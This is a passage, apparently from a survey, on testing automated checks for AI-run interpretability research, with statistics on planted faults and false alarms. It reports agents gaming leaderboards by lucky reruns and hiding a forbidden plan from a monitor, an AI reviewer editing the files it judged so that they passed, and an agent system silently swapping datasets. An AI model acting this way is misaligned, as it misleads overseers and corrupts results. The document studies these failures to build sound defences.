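Even simple tests like these are useful, because a software update can break code that used to work. In version 4.54 of the transformers library, the layers of Llama and Qwen models began returning their activations directly instead of inside a list-like container. Code that took the container's first element to get the activations would then get only those of the first text in the batch. A steering experiment on a batch of 20 prompts might steer only the first and report a weak effect. Dumas says this change caused silent bugs in many experiments, and that nnterp's tests detected it on the first day. He describes the tests as sanity checks that don't guarantee correctness.

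*interp-lab*, a toolkit released in 2026, covers the analysis after a run. It compares interventions on a feature with interventions on random features, on features that are active equally often, and on a placebo. It then gives the claim one of five grades: validated, plausible, needs causal evidence, weak or contradicted. Each grade comes with reason codes. The toolkit won't export a steering vector that hasn't passed its tests unless the user accepts an "unvalidated" stamp on the file. It can also test its own grades on artificial data that contain causal features and equally correlated decoys.

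There is little evidence that any of these tools catches mistakes in real research. Apart from the transformers update, their developers report no real errors that the tools caught, and none of these accounts includes an independent test. *interp-lab*'s self-test is a good idea, but the project's page gives no results from it. A team that adopts one of these tools should first plant a few known mistakes in its own code and see which ones the tool finds.

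### A language model as reviewer

Rules like these can't judge whether a conclusion follows from the results. Bai and colleagues built MechEvalAgent, a group of AI agents that run on Claude Code, to do this for interpretability research. It receives the research plan, the code and data, a walkthrough of the code and the final report. It then fills in a checklist of 23 yes-or-no items on three subjects:

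- **Coherence.** It checks whether the conclusions match the recorded results, whether the code follows the plan, and whether the report gives the uncertainty of its main results.
- **Reproducibility.** It runs the code. An agent in a fresh session then repeats the experiment without seeing the report, so it can't copy the expected answer. Another agent compares the results, which should agree to within 5%.
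- **Generalisability.** It gets up to three attempts to find a new model or new data for which the finding holds, and one successful example is enough.

The researchers tested MechEvalAgent on 30 research outputs. AI agents produced 20 of them, half as replications of known results and half as open-ended studies. The other ten were code repositories by human researchers. Over 90% of the outputs failed at least one reproducibility item. All 20 of the agents' outputs and four of the ten human repositories failed the item on uncertainty.

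Some of the best findings came from comparing a claim with a number in the same output. One report concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" a proposed circuit (a set of model components that supposedly performs a task), although the circuit alone retained −4.2% of the model's performance. In another study, switching off the proposed circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of switching off random components.

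Human reviewers who completed the same checklist agreed with MechEvalAgent on 89.3% of judgments about coherence, 80.6% about reproducibility and 81.1% about generalisability. For a version that saw the report but not the code, agreement was 84.7% on coherence, 26.4% on reproducibility and 24.4% on generalisability. Part of the drop on the last two is because an evaluator that can't run anything tends to mark items it can't verify as failed.

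MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 failures that the humans found, and the paper reports that it also found 51 issues they missed. The count of 51 is uncertain. The percentages in the paper's charts imply 68 further issues, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Some of the further issues are disagreements about what counts as a failure. For example, MechEvalAgent marked repeated blocks of code as redundant where the humans did not, which could account for up to 19 of them. The scoring rule also raises the count, because MechEvalAgent ran three times and an item failed if any run failed it. Using a majority vote instead raised overall agreement with the humans from just over 80% to 89.4%.

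The human reviewers were three of the paper's authors, and each output had only one reviewer. The study therefore shows that the tool agrees fairly well with its developers, but agreement with outside experts could be lower. The reviewers also found errors that the tool missed. For example, one report presented a neuron's score of +0.13 as an average over several tasks when it came from translation alone.

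The tool's main advantage is speed. It usually takes less than 30 minutes to review an agent's study and about an hour to review a repository written by people. It is probably best used as an extra reviewer that points people to specific lines of code, while the verdict still depends on the fixed statistical checks.

### Why detection is not correction

A good review is useful only if someone acts on it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas of language models and one about detecting changes in tabular data. Each agent had six days and $3,000 of credit for model calls. In this design, which the researchers call a shadow evaluation, the original authors then reviewed the agent's version of their paper. They rejected it in both cases.

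The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. A separate reviewing agent read each draft and never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later raised, such as that the set of traits was hand-picked. The agents reran some experiments and added robustness checks. But they answered the fundamental objections mostly by narrowing their claims and adding caveats until they could call the paper honest, and neither agent tried a different approach.

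The form of the feedback may have contributed. The reviews listed serious flaws alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. The agents could also choose which reviewer to believe. The most lenient outside AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited it in their final reports.

If a probe does no better than a length classifier, the team can honestly either collect better data or claim less. Adding a caveat is sometimes the right response, but it can also leave an unsupported claim almost unchanged. A pipeline can prevent this by tying each verdict to a particular claim. For example, if the verdict is "no gain over length shown", the team has to remove the claim that the probe detects deception, even if the surrounding paragraph includes caveats.

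The agents did correct errors that were more concrete. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught all five. Specific feedback such as "the report gives 0.66 and the saved scores give 0.72" may therefore be more useful to an agent than "the experiments are unconvincing".

Two papers are a small sample, though a repeat of one study with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems. The human reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers. Because both papers were poor, the study can't show whether the AI reviewers recognise quality or reject everything. Adding more papers would take a lot of work. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) report in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that their team spent over a hundred hours analysing the agents' logs.

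### Agents that exploit the metric

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating by their agents, which dropped their more marketable claims when the experiments failed. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study were trying to climb a leaderboard, and some of them cheated. A monitoring model read the logs behind 1,601 proposed methods and confirmed cheating in 39 of them (2.4%).

In 26 of the 39 cases, the agent ran the same model again, hoping noise would raise its score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases the agent wrote training data that imitated the format of a benchmark, and in eight it tried to hide a forbidden plan from the program that approved its code. Some cases involved more than one of these. Only one of the 39, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became the reported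 method. The monitor used the same model as the agents, Claude Opus 4.8, and could have missed some attempts.

Repeating an experiment is good practice unless the agent keeps only the best result, which inflates the score just as picking the best of 32 layers does. Reporting the highest of many scores creates the same bias even when the search is honest. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias in their own results, where each winning score was the best of roughly 150.

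### Keeping the checks out of the agent's reach

The experimenting agent shouldn't be able to edit a check, skip it, or choose which runs are checked. Instructions aren't enough to ensure this. In early tests, MechEvalAgent sometimes changed the source files it was judging so that it could pass them, even though its prompt forbade this. Bai and colleagues then restricted its access to the files and used version control to track changes.

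A rule is also weak if the agent can waive it. Kirgis and colleagues required their agents to explore for at least 48 hours before writing, but let a subagent waive this minimum if it judged the exploration sufficient. One agent stopped exploring after five hours. A reviewer outside the experiment, preferably a person, should therefore approve any override.

Chen and colleagues' system is closer to what a probing pipeline needs. Each agent described its method before training, and the system froze the description before any results came in. A monitor approved the exact code, and any edit required a new approval. A separate program scored only approved methods, and the operating system blocked the agents' access to the held-out data.

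In the invented experiment, the agent would submit the weights of its probe instead of a score. A separate program would keep the test responses where the agent can't read them and use them to score the probe. For steering, the agent would submit the vector, the layer and the coefficient. The program would generate the steered answers and the random-vector answers, and send them all to the same judge.

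The agent would get a verdict and a reason, but not the test scores, because it could use the scores to tune its next attempt. Even a pass or fail reveals a little information, so every submission has to count as another try in the correction for multiple tests. If the agent resubmits the same method with a new random seed, the program averages all the runs so that a single lucky one makes little difference.

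These checks don't have to slow down exploration. The agent can try anything on the 160 training responses and needs the separate program only to claim a result.

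## Testing whether the checks work

A check that passes every experiment because of a bug produces the same output as a working check when the team makes no mistakes. To tell the two apart, the team has to run the check on experiments whose flaws it already knows and count the misses and false alarms.

### Planting faults in sound experiments

The test has six steps.

1. Collect experiments that are sound.
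2. Copy them and plant one known fault in each copy, at several strengths.
3. Run the check on the originals and the copies.
4. Count the false alarms on the originals and the misses on the copies.
5. Plot the share of faults caught against the strength of the fault.
6. Choose the thresholds on one half of the experiments and report the error rates on the other half.

Sound experiments for testing the checks are hard to find. Even a probe for a property that the model certainly represents, such as whether a text is in French, should fail a comparison with text baselines, because a bag-of-words classifier also recognises French. To test that comparison, a team can add a fixed vector to the stored activations of a randomly chosen half of the responses, then label each response by whether it was chosen. The activations then contain a signal of known size that no text baseline can detect.

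Four faults cover much of what goes wrong in probing and steering:

| Fault | How to plant it | What to vary |
|---|---|---|
| No signal | Shuffle the labels before training | The share of labels shuffled |
| Leaked pairs | Shuffle the labels, then add reworded copies of test responses, with their labels, to the training set | The share of test responses that have a copy |
| Length confound | Replace the labels with ones that depend only on length and chance | How often length predicts the label |
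| Unspecific steering vector | Mix the real vector with a random one, keeping the total length the same | The share of the random vector |

With leaked pairs and the length confound, the new labels are unrelated to deception, so anything the probe finds comes from the fault. Shuffling only some of the labels or mixing in a little of a random vector leaves a real but weaker effect. These intermediate cases show how weak a real effect can be before the check raises false alarms.

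A stronger fault isn't always easier to catch. Suppose a team plants the length confound in experiments with 40 test responses, and the probe learns length and nothing else. A comparison with chance passes any probe that gets at least 26 right:

| How often length predicts the label | Faulty probes that pass |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4% |
| 60% | 32% |
| 70% | 81% |
| 80% | 99% |

A comparison with a length-only classifier handles the same fault much better. If the whole 95% interval for the probe's gain over that classifier must be above zero, at most about 2.5% of these probes pass, however strong the fault is. But the comparison also fails some sound probes, especially when the test set is small. Assuming the two classifiers make independent errors, a sound probe that is right 75% of the time, on data where length predicts nothing, fails about a third of the time with 40 test responses and less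 than 1% of the time with 160.

The error rates are estimates. If a check raises no false alarms on 20 sound experiments, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 16%. The team needs 73 sound experiments without a false alarm before the upper end of the Wilson interval falls to 5%. The two halves in step 6 also have to come from different original experiments. If both halves contain copies of the same original, the thresholds may fit its quirks.

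### How AI reviewers do on planted errors

Researchers have used planted errors mostly to test AI reviewers, which read a scientific paper and list its faults. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors involved numbers, mathematics, citations or general matters such as contradictions, and each was subtle, clear or blatant. A subtle numerical error was a small mismatch between the abstract and the main text, and a blatant one was a set of percentages that added up to more than 100. Each paper had three faulty copies, with at most four errors in each, and one unaltered copy.

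The better reviewers caught more of the blatant errors than the subtle ones, of which the best three systems caught 57–73%. The catch rate depended heavily on the model. With the same one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of the errors in the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.9%. The rate also varied by type of error, so an average can be misleading. The researchers' own system, SKEPTHICAL, caught 80% of the numerical errors in those papers but only 46.7% of the citation errors.

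The unaltered copies were real papers that could contain real errors, so the researchers had to judge whether each flag on them was correct. Mathematics flags were the least reliable. Among the stronger systems, 30% of mathematics flags were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Language models and software did nearly all of the judging, and a person checked the detection results for only one paper. A team that builds its own sound experiments doesn't need to judge these flags, because it knows that any flag on them is false.

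Human reviewers aren't a high standard for automated checks to beat. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that reviewers in controlled trials found between a quarter and a third of the errors inserted into manuscripts.

A reviewer's accuracy also depends on what material it is given. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) had a language model look for methodological flaws in research by AI agents. Its accuracy was 51%, about chance, when it was given only the final paper, and 74% when it was also given the logs and code.

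The same researchers also used a trap that would suit a probing pipeline. To catch systems that look at the test labels, they flipped the labels of 20% or 30% of the test examples. A system that never sees the test labels should then score no more than about 80% or 70%, respectively. In four of 20 runs, an agent system called The AI Scientist v2 reported 97% or more because it had replaced the dataset with a smaller or artificial one, not because it had looked at the test labels. It didn't always disclose the replacement in its papers.

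### How far to trust a flag

The probability that a flag is right depends on the share of experiments that are flawed, as well as on the check's detection and false-alarm rates. Suppose 40 of 200 experiments are flawed, and a check flags 80% of the flawed ones and 10% of the sound ones. It flags 32 flawed experiments and 16 sound ones, so 32 of its 48 flags are right, or 67%. Of the 152 experiments it passes, 8 are flawed.

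If d is the detection rate, a the false-alarm rate and f the share of experiments that are flawed, then

share of flags that are right = d·f / (d·f + a·(1 − f))

If only 10 of the 200 experiments were flawed, the same check would raise 8 correct flags and 19 false ones, so only 30% of its flags would be correct. On a test set with equal numbers of sound and flawed experiments, 89% of its flags would be correct. A developer who reports only the 89% will mislead anyone whose experiments are mostly sound. Reporting d and a is better because users can then put in their own f.

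The meaning of a published false-positive rate also depends on its denominator. Zubeldia and colleagues report the share of flags that were false. For SKEPTHICAL on the unaltered astrophysics papers, this was 2.8% of 106 flags, or three flags. If the three were on different papers, 3 of the 15 papers (20%) received a false flag.

A team can estimate f from how often the check raises a flag:

f = (share of experiments flagged − a) / (d − a)

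In the example, the check flags 24% of experiments, so f = (0.24 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 0.20, which is correct. The estimate is accurate only if the check catches natural flaws about as often as planted ones.

### Ten checks at once

Suppose a pipeline runs ten independent checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate. The probability that a sound experiment gets at least one flag is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

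A team that sees 40% of its good experiments fail will soon switch the pipeline off. The Bonferroni correction gives each check a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, which lowers the share of good experiments that fail to 4.9% but lets more flaws through. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also mentions the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the highest rank k at which the p-value is at most k × 0.05/10, and flags the k smallest. If the tests are independent, at most 5% of its flags are false on average. The procedure suits a team that runs one check on many experiments and can accept a few false flags among the correct ones.

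Another option is to repeat a failed check on fresh data and flag the experiment only if the check fails again. This lowers the false-alarm rate per check from 5% to 0.25%, and the chance of at least one false alarm in ten checks to about 2.5%, but it also lowers a detection rate of 80% to 64%.

These corrections suit checks that look for evidence of a fault. Most checks on probing and steering instead require evidence that the experiment beats chance, a length classifier, random weights or random vectors. They raise a false alarm when a sound experiment has too little data to provide that evidence. If an experiment has an 80% chance of passing each of four independent comparisons, it has only a 41% chance of passing all four.

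Stricter thresholds would make sound experiments fail more often, and they aren't needed. Adding other comparisons doesn't make a probe that has learned only length more likely to pass the comparison with length. More data would help, because it raises a sound experiment's chance of passing each comparison. Raising that chance from 95% to 99% raises the chance of passing all four from 81% to 96%.

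### An agent that analyses shuffled data

A team can test a whole pipeline in the same way, by running it on data with nothing to find. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues did this with OpenAI's Codex, an AI agent that writes and runs code, in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026). They gave it 11 tables of research data from the BLADE benchmark, each with a yes-or-no question, and asked it to answer on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes).

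To remove the signal, they shuffled each column of a table independently, which breaks all links between the columns. They ran the agent 100 times each on the shuffled and real versions of every dataset. In both cases they varied things that shouldn't affect the answer, such as replacing the column names with generic ones, adding irrelevant columns, or telling the agent that they expected a yes or a no.

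They then applied two tests. The Yes check asks whether the agent's average answer on the real data is above 50. It resamples the 100 answers many times, and the p-value is the share of resamples with an average of 50 or less. The Overlap check compares the distribution of answers on the real data, f, with the distribution on the shuffled data, g:

overlap = ∫ min(f(x), g(x)) dx

The overlap is 0 if the two distributions are completely separate and 1 if they are identical. A dataset needs an overlap below 0.2 to pass.

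| Question | Average, shuffled | Average, real | Overlap | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do students give better ratings to good-looking instructors? | 7.2 | 69.9 | 0.00 | Both |
| Do humans lose more teeth than other primates? | 26.5 | 93.9 | 0.02 | Both |
| Do darker-skinned footballers get more red cards? | 23.2 | 64.3 | 0.05 | Both |
| Do age, sex and help affect how well chimpanzees crack nuts? | 30.4 | 70.0 | 0.07 | Both |
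| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 29.8 | 53.5 | 0.10 | Both |
| Do schools with fewer students per teacher do better? | 17.3 | 55.8 | 0.28 | Yes check only |
| Do group size and location affect who wins contests between monkey groups? | 24.5 | 29.9 | 0.54 | Neither |
| Do people take hurricanes with feminine names less seriously? | 21.1 | 27.6 | 0.55 | Neither |
| Does a simplified page layout help people with dyslexia read faster? | 24.6 | 21.4 | 0.68 | Neither |
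| Does having children reduce extramarital affairs? | 30.5 | 20.5 | 0.75 | Neither |
| Does children's reliance on social information vary with age and culture? | 31.9 | 34.5 | 0.84 | Neither |

The mortgage and school questions show why the researchers use two tests. The agent's average answers to the two questions were similar, but its answers about schools overlapped much more with its answers on shuffled data. Failing both tests doesn't mean the agent made a mistake, since its average answer on those five datasets was no. Relying on one run is risky, though, because for each of the 11 questions, at least one run on the real data gave a yes.

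The agent also answered yes in some runs on shuffled data. In one, it tested whether having children was linked to affairs, got p-values of 0.78 and 0.87, and answered 80. In others, it tried several analyses and based its answer on the most favourable one.

The results also depended on the choice of null. Rewolinski and colleagues replaced the shuffled data with artificial data in which the other columns explained 1% of the variation in the outcome, so passing now required a link clearly stronger than that. The football and mortgage questions no longer passed, because even a 1% link can be statistically significant in a large dataset, and the agent answered yes when it found one. The evidence for a link was as good as before, but it didn't show that the link was clearly stronger than 1%.

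To test the checks, the researchers generated outcomes in which the other columns explained none, 1% or 10% of the variation. With no signal, all 11 datasets failed both checks. As the signal grew, the answers generally rose and the overlap fell, except for two questions that asked about a link in the opposite direction to the real one.

They also measured how often the Yes check passes an agent that is exactly undecided. They shifted each dataset's 100 answers so that the average was 50, then drew 1,000 new samples from them. The check should pass 5% of these samples. It passed 4.3% overall, but 12.2% on the question about teeth, where the answers varied very little. The check can fail badly with only two or three runs. If all the answers are above 50, the average of every resample is too, and the p-value is about 0.0001 even if the agent is undecided. A program should therefore not apply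 the test to so few runs.

The Yes check measures how consistently the agent says yes, so more runs lower the p-value without adding evidence about mortgages or schools. Shuffling every column removes correlations due to confounding as well as those due to real effects, so an agent that consistently mistakes a confound for an effect can pass both checks.

### Published explanations as an answer key

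Another way to test an automated system is to see whether it reproduces published findings. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* examines this approach with an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1. The agent had to explain what each component does in six circuits that earlier papers had described. Most of the components were attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention. A second model, GPT-5, matched the agent's explanations to the published ones.

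The agent did fairly well, but no better than a version that received a fixed set of results and answered in one pass. The score depends only on the final explanation, so it gives no credit for designing a good experiment.

The published explanations can also be wrong or incomplete. One paper said a head attends to the previous token. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, so the researchers tried 150 other texts. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. If a test of a check assumes such a finding is sound, it will count a justified flag as a false alarm.

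The third problem is memorisation. One of the six circuits completes the "John gave a drink to" sentences from the GPT-2 example about "the keys". Claude could list this circuit's heads and what they do without running any experiments. This was easy to overlook because Claude never mentioned recognising the task, and its explanations contained mistakes and mostly used different terms from the original paper. For some other circuits, it could guess a plausible mechanism from the task alone.

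To see how much the agent relied on its experiments, the researchers replaced each result with a mixture:

(1 − α) × real result + α × randomly permuted result

Accuracy fell substantially only when the noise level α was above 0.7. The agent therefore used the results, since pure noise would not have lowered its accuracy if it had relied on memory alone. Below 0.7, the test is ambiguous because the agent may have relied on memory or may still have been able to see the pattern through the noise.

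The researchers propose a test that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's predictions. Each head has one set of weights that determines which tokens it reads (KQ) and another that determines what it writes (OV). The researchers exchange each set separately and measure how far the predicted probabilities for the next token move, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which is 0 when nothing changes:

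distance between two heads = ½ (√JSD after exchanging KQ + √JSD after exchanging OV)

In a good grouping, each head is close to the others in its group and far from the rest. The silhouette score measures this on a scale from −1 to 1. Across five tasks, random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18, and published groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent's groupings averaged between −0.13 and 0.07.

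In four of the five tasks, groupings with better silhouette scores also tended to match the published groupings better, but in the fifth there was almost no relation. This is modest support, and it is partly circular, because it validates the new test against published groupings that the paper calls unreliable. The test also assesses only the grouping, so it would not catch an agent that put the right heads together but described their job wrongly. The researchers call the test a proof of concept.

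### Natural faults can be harder to catch

Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, which would make the measured detection rate too high. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. His first set was too easy to show differences between AI reviewers, so he made it harder by deleting information as well as inserting mistakes. The best system then caught 71 of the 100 errors. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them deletions. One deletion removed a statement that the paper reported every measure and exclusion, and no reviewer pointed out that it was missing. The equivalent for a probing experiment would be to delete the scores of the 12 worst layers from the run record and see whether any check detects the omission.

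Litvak says that nobody knows how well his errors match those in real papers. He considers estimating how common each type of error is from how often reviewers catch it. If they catch one in ten errors of some type, the true number is about ten times what they report. This fails for a type that reviewers never catch, because they have no reported errors to scale up.

A real fault from another project shows how ordinary such errors can be. *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure* (2026) describes an analysis with six automatic guards, which still got one line of code wrong twice. The line computed the standard error of a difference between four independently measured averages. The correct formula is

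√(s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + s₄²)

or 2s if all four standard errors equal s. The first version used an outdated number of random seeds, which made the noise look too large, and it returned "not decidable". The second version used the average of the four standard errors, which is only s. Halving the noise produced a positive finding, which the researchers withdrew the same day. The correct version again returned "not decidable".

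The guards didn't catch this error, and neither did a pre-registered plan, a power calculation or a fixed stopping rule. The researchers found it when they worked out the noise from scratch for a follow-up experiment. The guards couldn't have caught another bug, in the function that computed correlations, because they checked only the data, which were correct.

Teams can collect natural faults from their own version control history. Every bug fix marks an experiment that was wrong before the fix, and the team can run its current checks on the earlier version. Reblitz-Richardson's six measurement failures would also make good test cases, because each returned a plausible number instead of an error. One was a faulty control that used random directions with the same pattern of variation as the activations. These are a stricter comparison than ordinary random vectors, but in some cases they made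 every direction look typical. A check built on that control would flag sound experiments along with flawed ones.

### Checks that miss the same faults

If three checks each miss 20% of flaws, the share that gets past all three is 0.8% when their misses are independent and 20% when they all miss the same flaws. A team can test which case applies by planting faults and recording the results in a table with a row for each fault and a column for each check. Any row without a detection is a fault that all three checks missed.

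Using several language models as reviewers can help less than their number suggests. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine model judges that agreed so often in their errors that it was worth about two independent votes. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, a common formula for the equivalent number of independent judges is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

By this formula, nine judges are worth two when ρ is about 0.44.

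Litvak's reviewers overlapped less in the errors they caught. The best one caught 71 and all of them together caught 93, so combining them helped a lot. But it also adds up their false alarms, which he didn't measure.

Checks on a probe can miss a property that none of them tests for. For example, a lie detector that responds to whether a reply follows instructions could pass the comparisons with chance, length, random weights and random vectors. Testing it on data where the link between lying and following instructions is reversed would reveal the problem, but adding another comparison of the same kind wouldn't.

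### No answer key for real models

There seems to be no published benchmark that plants faults in probing and steering experiments and scores checks on whether they catch them. SAEScientist-Bench scores agents that search for features, and Bai and colleagues measured how often MechEvalAgent agrees with human reviewers. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) comes closer because it evaluates rules for accepting findings in interpretability and other sciences.

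One of its audits concerns a tool that divides a model's written reasoning into stages. The researchers compared genuine reasoning on 24 maths problems with three kinds of spoiled text: the same steps in a different order, reasoning about another problem, and pieces from unrelated solutions. They also joined two solutions to the same problem, so the text contained a real restart for the tool to detect. The audit was inconclusive. The researchers had to use a much smaller model than the tool's developers did, because the original didn't fit on their hardware.

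SIEVE's developer worried that the tool might call every probe "confounded". A check like that would catch every planted fault, so only testing it on sound experiments would reveal the problem. Sound experiments are much harder to construct, because the tester has to know that a real model contains a mechanism, and no method guarantees this as simply as shuffled labels or random weights guarantee that there is nothing to find.

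A team can train a small model to follow a known rule, such as giving false answers whenever the question mentions a certain city. The team then knows what the model does, but not which activations carry the rule. If several mechanisms can each produce the behaviour, removing one may not change the behaviour, and a check that requires it to disappear would then reject a direction the model uses.

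 SIEVE's wording allows for this, since its verdict "not necessary" means only that the behaviour can reach the output by other routes.

Experts can disagree about real models too. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third study found that both were partly right, but that they could not be compared directly because of their methods. A team that tests its checks on published work should leave such disputed cases out of its error counts and report how many it left out.
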